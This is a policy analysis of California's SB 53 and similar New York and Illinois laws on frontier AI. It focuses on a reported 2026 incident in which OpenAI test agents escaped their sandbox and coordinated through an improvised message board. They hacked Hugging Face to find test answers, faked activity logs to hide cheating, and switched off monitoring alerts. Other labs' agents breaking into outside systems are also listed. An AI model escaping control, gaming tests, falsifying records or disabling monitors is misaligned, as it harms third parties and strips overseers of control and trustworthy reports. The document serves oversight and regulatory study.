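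| Information | Who receives it under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, and material changes to it | The public |
| Transparency report for each released model | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Cal OES |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Cal OES, which may pass it to other officials |
| Anonymized totals of incidents | The legislature and the governor, yearly from January 2027 |
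| Redacted passages of published documents | Nobody outside the company |
| The full risk assessment behind a summary | Nobody outside the company |
| Date and size of a training run | Nobody outside the company |
| Theft of weights that has injured nobody | Nobody outside the company |

Companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the original for five years. They don't have to send the original to the state, so Cal OES has no routine way to check whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. The five-year rule would help an investigator who already had a reason to ask for the original.

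The confidential reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law under which anyone can request government documents. Cal OES must restrict the summaries of internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". The agency and the attorney general may forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The statute does not mention forwarding the internal-use summaries, so federal testers about to examine a model may not learn what its developer has told California about it.

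From January 2027, Cal OES must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymized and combined. It will be hard to make these reports both anonymous and informative. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a reader who knows that an incident involved, say, a coding agent and a stolen password could probably guess which company was involved. The annual report covers only incidents, and the law requires no public account of the internal-use summaries, even in totals.

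### The dispute over confidentiality

California's constitution requires legislators to justify a law that limits public access to official records. The Legislature explained that the reports might contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". This reason is easy to accept for some incidents. For example, a report might describe a way around a model's safeguards that hasn't been fixed, and publishing it would help anyone who wanted to use it.

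Charnock and colleagues described further risks of disclosing how companies use models internally. Disclosing the share of computing power a company devotes to internal models reveals part of its research strategy, and the relationship between two models can reveal a new training run well before the resulting model is released. If one company announced that it had moved most of its computers to automated research, its competitors might feel they had to do the same. A precise description of how a company monitors its models could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid the monitoring.

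Charnock and colleagues replied that companies could publish a general summary and keep the details for regulators and trusted third parties. A company could wait a short time before announcing how its models are related, and report computation as a relative figure instead of in hours of chip time. Its reputation could still suffer if officials disliked what they read, but Charnock and colleagues argued that a developer is better off hearing about a dangerous practice before it causes an accident.

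SB 53 already uses a similar compromise for its public documents, which companies publish with redactions. The law could have treated assessments of internal use the same way, and an earlier version of the bill would have made them public. The exemption from the records law also has no end date, so an incident report remains exempt years after the company has fixed the flaw, when there is little security reason left to keep it secret.

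Secrecy is therefore much easier to justify for a report about a live vulnerability than for a quarterly summary that contains few details. The best argument for keeping the summaries confidential is that companies might be franker. If Larkfield knew that journalists would read its answer about tests, it would probably replace "we have not checked" with a paragraph about its commitment to rigorous evaluation. But SB 53 gives officials who read the frank answer no power to demand a better one.

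### The first year

Much of the public disclosure that SB 53 requires was already existing practice. The legislature had found that the major developers voluntarily published safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Some companies also disclosed facts about internal use that the law would have let them keep confidential. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used its Mythos model widely in the later stages of the model's development, and reported a fourfold average increase in their productivity. Each company chose which facts to disclose, so readers can't use them to compare the two.

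Far less is known about the confidential reports than about the published plans. Cal OES set up an online portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, described on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page gives no count of the reports received, and the first annual report is not due until January 2027. If that report lists no incidents, the reason could be that nothing serious happened, that the definitions excluded what did happen, or that a company failed to report it.

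The most serious public accusation under the law came in September 2026 from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and had read the published documents. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group alleged OpenAI had violated SB 53 at least three times that year.

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier required particular safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Nolan and Forlini, the system cards for these models did not include a tier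 for any of the dangers.

OpenAI had assessed the models under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyberattack capability. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its work on serious risks, and said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices fit particular legal requirements.

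This answer is weakened by the governance framework's specific commitment to assign a tier to each danger, which goes beyond describing OpenAI's other practices. The law requires a large developer to follow its framework and to summarize the resulting assessments when it releases a model. OpenAI therefore seems to have broken its commitment if it never assigned the tiers, and should probably have published a summary if it assigned them privately. It could still argue that its other evaluations are equivalent, but that would be difficult for loss of control if the Midas Project is right that those evaluations don't cover it.

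Nolan and Forlini reported no action by the state. Three violations would cost at most $3 million, if a court treated each release as one violation.

The episode is evidence in favor of publication. A small nonprofit could compare OpenAI's promise with its system cards without a subpoena or an inside source, but only because the promise was precise. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies choose their own rules and that the law only makes them follow them. A company that reads about this dispute may well decide to leave tiers out of its next framework.

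### Implementing "verify"

The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted that the state would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. It argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, was more hopeful. It was published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organization. A government that regulates a fast-moving technology too early may be stuck with bad rules, and one that waits may act after the damage. The report presents SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because the law lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence, which legislators can use to write better rules later. The report says this approach also empowers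 government bodies to verify companies' claims.

ARI's description is closer to the text of the statute. Officials can receive and review reports, but SB 53 does not authorize them to inspect a company, test a model or order an audit. They would need other laws, or the company's cooperation, to do so.

The Carnegie report identified early choices that could determine how well the law works, including which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should triage information about incidents. The level of detail may be the hardest to change, because the statute requires only that a company describe its approach. The attorney general could treat a very vague framework as noncompliant, but a court would have to agree. Cal OES has more control over triage. Its portal accepts reports from anyone, so staff will need to separate reports of dangerous models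 from complaints about annoying ones, and they may have only a few plain lines to judge from.

Singer and colleagues considered SB 53 insufficient. They wanted California to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They know the law closely, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. Singer was also a lead writer of the 2025 California Report, and one member of the writing group has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic.

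Newsom's administration has moved in the same direction. In November 2026 it recommended broader incident reporting and mandatory independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These measures would go well beyond the audits that legislators cut from SB 53 about 14 months earlier.

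## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face and what the reporting rules missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The break-in was the first big test of SB 53's incident reporting rules, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. It ran the agents in an environment that should have had no open access to the internet. The agents got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

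The intrusion involved two models. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so SB 53 would never have required a transparency report on it.

The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behavior with OpenAI's permission. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents took passwords and private code. Hugging Face found that they had also opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

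### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come mostly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this at about the time |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags odd network activity, which staff trace to ExploitGym | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
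| July 5 | Staff find a takeover of an internal software service and shut the service down | OpenAI's incident responders |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected and stopped them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but nobody had identified the attacker |
| July 20 | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
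| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | The public, now with a detailed account of the earlier warnings |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model the system used. Hugging Face had already told law enforcement. The attorneys general of 15 states later identified the agency as the FBI in a letter released by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

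Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about its research systems. Staff who investigated found Hugging Face passwords among the files that the agents had stored, and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. California's lawsuit instead alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In either version, OpenAI did not recognize what its agents had done until about a week after they had finished.

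The earlier warnings matter more for regulation. On June 27, staff already knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board, and decided to let the test continue. After the July 5 takeover, they fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted hacking tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages. Something similar happened at Larkfield, where a manager filed the missing log as an ordinary bug.

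### The four kinds of incident, one by one

SB 53's first category covers stealing or tampering with a model's weights, but only if someone dies or is hurt. Nobody died or was hurt in the intrusion, so it falls outside this category regardless of what the agents copied.

The intrusion partly fits SB 53's catastrophe category. The conduct the law lists includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and this was plainly one. But the harm, some stolen code and five opened datasets, was far below the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

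OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". In ordinary English, "loss of control" describes it best. But the statute again requires death or bodily injury, so hundreds of agents can escape a company's control and attack another company without creating a duty to report.

The remaining category, deception, is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. The law excludes tests designed to provoke the deceptive behavior itself, but OpenAI designed ExploitGym to provoke hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggested when it reported that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

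There was also evidence of deception. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the evaluator. OpenAI could argue that fooling the grader of a test is different from undermining a company's "controls or monitoring". It could also dispute that the behavior showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", though that would be awkward after it called the incident unprecedented.

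Jonathan Snow of Cal OES, a state agency, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. An agency spokesperson told the site that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan chairs the committee that held the hearing. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), however, says it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold.

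"Unclear" is probably the better reading. Cal OES is right about three of the categories, but the fourth depends on what the agents did to their logs, and Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report. The agency's worry about a flood of trivial reports is reasonable in principle, but only a few companies train frontier models, and an agency that already handles wildfires could read a few dozen more reports a year.

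A required report would also have come too late to tell the state anything new about this attack. The 15-day reporting period would have run from July 20 to August 4, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly.

### What the states' investigations added

Much of the early information came from OpenAI and from reviewers it had invited. As reviewers, METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI knew of irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, according to Mission Local. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, told the site that this left open what the company knew and when.

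State attorneys general can ask that, using powers that are not specific to AI. The 15 who wrote to OpenAI on August 3 demanded that it preserve 11 kinds of records, including staff complaints about test safeguards, and warned of court sanctions if it did not.

The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) followed with a subpoena later in August. It defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" to include any other case that month in which OpenAI's models had entered a computer or account without authorization. This was sensible because subpoenas are usually limited to what lawyers already know to ask about, and the broad definition let Alabama's lawyers ask about attacks they had never heard of.

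California served its own subpoena on September 30 as part of an ongoing investigation (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16. According to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

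If both figures are right, the investigation revealed the existence of at least 54 incidents the public had not heard about. The total doesn't show how serious they were. Some may have been an agent opening a web page it should not have. Officials and the public can't judge the severity without the details, which the complaint alleges OpenAI refused to give. The complaint says the company answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

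The other main allegations are that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its internal policies, and misled the public by promising strict control over its experiments. No court has ruled on these allegations. In its own report, OpenAI confirms the dates of several warnings and concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. The court would have to decide whether that amounts to recklessness or to ordinary mistakes by busy staff.

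The suit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a community shares. It does not rely on SB 53. Bonta argues, in effect, that unsafe AI tests endanger everyone with a computer on the internet. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two OpenAI entities would together owe $400,000, a trivial sum for them. The state is also seeking the profits from the alleged violations and court orders that would change how OpenAI runs its tests, which could matter a great deal.

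Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions, and said the company would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office. His first point is fair, since other companies have had similar incidents, but it doesn't address the allegation about the subpoenas.

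Boone also reported a disclosure that may fit SB 53 better than the attack on Hugging Face. In early October, OpenAI said it had found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If those agents did so deceptively and outside a test, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and OpenAI would have to argue about the level of risk.

### How similar incidents came out

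Other companies' models had also broken into outside systems during tests. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from the end of September, describes how several of these cases became public. Mission Local reports another case from Germany.

| Developer | What its models did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Hacked into three organizations | Anthropic announced it |
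| Meta | Hacked into one company | Meta disclosed it, after Anthropic had described a related problem |
| Google | Hacked into three companies in May | Google confirmed it after *The Wall Street Journal* asked |
| OpenAI | Hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it |
| OpenAI | Entered an Australian government health statistics portal on June 18 | Australia's prime minister announced it |
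| OpenAI | Tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website | Transluce, an AI research lab, reported it |

Anthropic's disclosure is the clearest case of a company volunteering bad news about itself, though it came after the Hugging Face attack had already made such events a major story. Google's disclosure shows that a company's silence is weak evidence that nothing has happened. When KQED covered the Hugging Face attack in July, it warned that companies that had disclosed no incidents might still have had them, and by then Google's models had already broken into three companies.

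Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the intrusion, which had exposed no personal information. His complaint suggests that Australian officials had not noticed it themselves. Victims can't always report an intrusion that the developer hasn't disclosed, because they may not know it happened.

Irregular, the company that ran the tests in the Google and Meta cases, said Meta's episode involved a fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. One supplier's mistake could therefore affect several developers at once. A confidential system for sharing incidents among developers, like the one Kolt and colleagues proposed in 2024, might have warned the others sooner. SB 53 has no such system, and Cal OES has nothing to pass on if developers conclude they have no duty to report.

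### OpenAI's proposal

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers or accessing confidential information, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one executive, Darren Kimura, questioned the company's motive, suggesting that smaller competitors might struggle to afford such controls, which would help OpenAI keep its lead. OpenAI may still be right about the monitoring even if that is one of its motives.

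A monitoring duty would not by itself have made the July event reportable, because the four definitions would stay the same, but it might have stopped the attack. During ExploitGym, OpenAI did not run the automatic review system that guards its commercial products. It later ran the system on a sample of the agents' activity and found that it would have flagged many of their dangerous actions. That finding benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that a rule against running such tests unmonitored would be worth the expense.

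Still, OpenAI's existing tools raised alarms on June 27 and July 5. Staff looked into both and carried on. A law that requires monitoring would also have to address who reads the alerts and when those people must stop a test.

### Assembly Bill 1

Bauer-Kahan introduced a broader fix, Assembly Bill 1, on December 7. According to Bauer-Kahan's office, it would extend incident reporting to the kinds of loss of control seen over the summer, cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours, and require a report within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. The state would assign "embedded evaluators" to work inside large developers, and Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about one.

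The bill, which Bonta is co-sponsoring, would also cover more models and companies. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, it would lower the training threshold to 10^25 FLOP and define a large developer as one that spends over $100 million a year on frontier research, instead of defining it by revenue. The new definition would include well-funded start-ups with few sales, which SB 53 treats as small. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, strongly endorsed the bill, assuming legislators would fix some technical problems.

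Lost Coast Outpost reported that the bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which injured nobody, but Bauer-Kahan's office says the bill's wider list of incidents does.

For the attack itself, the faster deadline would have gained almost nothing. OpenAI recognized its agents' role on July 20 and told the public on July 21, which is when a 24-hour report would have been due. The takeover of July 5 is a better test of the bill:

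- Under a 15-day rule, OpenAI could have waited until July 20 to report it, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.
- Under a 24-hour rule, Cal OES would have heard by July 6, a day before the hacking tests resumed and five days before agents broke into Hugging Face.

With the power to issue emergency orders, Cal OES could then have told OpenAI not to restart the tests until someone had checked the repairs. This assumes that the final bill would cover a takeover confined to the developer's own network and that the agency had staff able to question OpenAI's engineers within a day, neither of which is certain. A law limited to break-ins that reach other companies would not cover the internal takeover, which was the most useful warning in the episode.

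The AI Kill Switch Act, a proposal in Congress, has a bigger gap. Two House members introduced it on July 23 and named the attack as an example of the danger. But its reporting duty applies only to events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, so it would apparently have excluded the attack. Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, could block AB 1 altogether. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years, though nobody had formally introduced it by early December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

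### Events the developer has not noticed

Between July 11 and July 19, no reporting rule could have made OpenAI disclose the attack, because OpenAI did not know about it. A deadline that starts at discovery can give a company a reason to look less carefully. Requiring developers to monitor their tests reduces that problem, and so would penalties for failing to investigate an obvious alert.

Embedded evaluators could help if they can see security alerts as well as finished safety assessments. An evaluator who read the June 27 alert might have asked why the test was still running. But some of OpenAI's leaders did not understand what the agents were doing, so an outsider with less access could easily have missed it.

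The state could also collect reports from victims. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server before either company understood the connection. If Cal OES had received a July 6 report from OpenAI about a takeover of that server and a July 16 report from Hugging Face that mentioned the server, an official who read both might have made the link several days before OpenAI did.

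## New York and Illinois: registration, faster reports and outside audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) are modeled on SB 53 but go further in some respects. Both take effect on January 1, 2027. They require large developers to register with the state and to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days SB 53 allows. Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit, which no other state does.

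| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must register | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
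| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### New York's register and its new office

A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement lists the company's identity and contact details and, if the company is privately or closely held, ownership information. Large developers also pay a share of the state's costs of running the system.

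SB 53 has no such register, so Larkfield, the imaginary developer, would appear on an official list for the first time, with a named contact. But the statement doesn't cover training runs, so New York would know that Larkfield builds frontier models but not that it plans to train one in March.

The statements go to the Department of Financial Services, which mostly supervises banks and insurers. A new office there will administer the act and can write regulations. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the office can also enforce parts of the act against large developers and approve federal rules that companies may follow instead of New York's when they report incidents. The state attorney general enforces other parts. The office's most useful power may be writing regulations, because officials could clarify vague duties without waiting for legislators to amend the law.

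New York's legislature first passed a stricter version of the act, which allowed fines of $10 million, and $30 million for later violations, according to JD Supra. It would also have let the attorney general read each company's unredacted safety plan. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that under the final version the new office receives the developers' reports instead.

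### What counts as an incident

The final RAISE Act requires developers to report nearly the same things as California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in March 2026, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* found that the two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York also adopted California's four kinds of critical safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that the deception category has the same exception for tests designed to provoke deception.

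The earlier version was much broader. It covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, even if it had not yet done so. Mondaq gives several examples:

- a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested
- unauthorized access to a model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or organizational controls

Under that version, a developer would have had to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt yet. The takeover of OpenAI's internal software service on July 5, 2026, would probably also have counted. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 8, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. New York dropped the broader definition about four months before the attack.

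The faster deadline is therefore a smaller improvement than it looks. It helps if a theft of weights has already injured someone, but not if a dangerous event falls outside all four categories. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, lists the same four brief items for the report as in California. That is reasonable because a company may not know much more after three days, but the state will have to ask for further details.

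### Who audits whom in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Large developers must register from January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later.

The audit duty applies to large developers, under the same revenue test as in California, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each must hire an independent third party to check its compliance every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days, and send the results to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The act also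 sets requirements for access and record-keeping, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. Cooley (2026), another law firm, described this as a move from self-reported safety programs to external verification.

Suppose Larkfield's framework promises to record everything its models do inside the company. An auditor who compares a sample of servers with their activity logs could find the missing log. A promise of "appropriate monitoring" would give the auditor much less to test. If the framework never mentions that models may behave better when they recognize a test, Larkfield could follow it fully and still have a dangerous model.

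### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest what an outside audit might find. Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report and shares a fuller private version with reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, discusses the danger of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its argument has eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims support the conclusion that even if a model were misaligned, the company's precautions would probably prevent a catastrophe in most cases.

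In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on the private report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but it removed nothing. Its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

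The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. This offers little reassurance, since capabilities are growing quickly. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

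The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the published report could not have discovered. But the reviewers saw them only because Anthropic had included them in the private version, and a company that wanted to mislead its reviewers could have left them out.

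METR has also done a review with much wider access. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in mid-October. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

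The public report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with what METR had read in private. In that material, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate, but most readers would not have guessed that the figure was so close to 2.

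Wider access didn't mean the public learned more. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. Illinois will face the same problem when companies redact their audit reports.

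Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems before the reviewers start work. In July, Anthropic announced three break-ins that it had found by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found a fourth case in August, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. They came across the set while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

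Reviewers also catch ordinary mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

All of these reviews assessed whether the risk was low. An Illinois auditor has the narrower task of checking whether the company followed its framework, and may never assess the risk itself, as METR did.

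### Can the auditors be independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argued that even METR is too close to the companies, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that financial auditors face stricter rules, under which an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

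Illinois has dealt with part of this criticism by requiring the audit by law, so a developer can't cancel it. But the developer still chooses the auditor and presumably pays them, and an auditor who writes a harsh report may not be hired again the next year. A ban on financial interests would stop an auditor from owning shares in the company but wouldn't remove that pressure. When economists tested the problem in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully once the factories no longer chose and paid them.

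Auditors may also be hard to find, because the work takes people who understand frontier models and AI companies want to hire them too. The shortage may be manageable if the task is to check a framework, since audit firms have a year to recruit and only a handful of companies will need an audit. Finding people who can judge whether a model is safe would be harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warned that people were talking about auditing before the science was ready. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra wanted the evidence about risk to be public so that more people could help work out the standards.

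The lack of settled audit methods is a good reason not to treat a clean audit as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to have no audits at all, since METR found useful things without such methods.

### Is there a patchwork?

Companies and their lawyers often complain that state AI laws form a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) used that word in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* for the rules that SB 315 joined. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), writing for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argued in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. Their constitutional argument relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that bars states from placing excessive burdens on interstate trade even if Congress has not acted. They thought proposals like those in California and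 New York risked imposing costs on the rest of the country that far outweighed the local benefits.

Audits are probably a modest expense for the companies that bear most of the cost. If a yearly audit cost $5 million, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Senior engineers' time could cost more than the auditor's fee.

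The three frontier laws are also unusually similar. Davis Wright Tremaine called them a de facto national standard, and DLA Piper (2026) said much the same. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. A developer that reports every qualifying incident within 72 hours will meet the ordinary deadline in all three states, but it still has to file a separate report in each.

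Defenders of state laws also have a less convincing reply. The Consumer Federation of America pointed out that only 219 AI bills became law in 2025, about 21% of those under consideration, but that is still a lot of new laws for a company that operates everywhere. The small number of states with comprehensive laws on frontier developers, only three, is more relevant.

The complaint about who should decide remains even when state laws are similar. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer objected that a few Democratic states were imposing their will on the rest of the country. They have a point that these laws have effects beyond state borders. A company is likely to have one safety framework for all its models, so an audit that Illinois requires will examine practices that affect users in every state. Their objection would be stronger if Congress had passed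 its own standard.

### Federal attempts to override the states

In December 2025, after a proposed moratorium on state AI laws failed in Congress, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. The order led Colorado, Utah and Texas to narrow or roll back legislation, but *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that it did not stop California, New York or Illinois, and describes their three frontier laws as an apparently coordinated set. An executive order can't override a state law by itself; any challenge would need further action by an agency or a court (JD Supra, *From Transparency to Oversight*).

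Congress could override state laws, as several draft bills propose. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. But according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, which is twice as often as Illinois does. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

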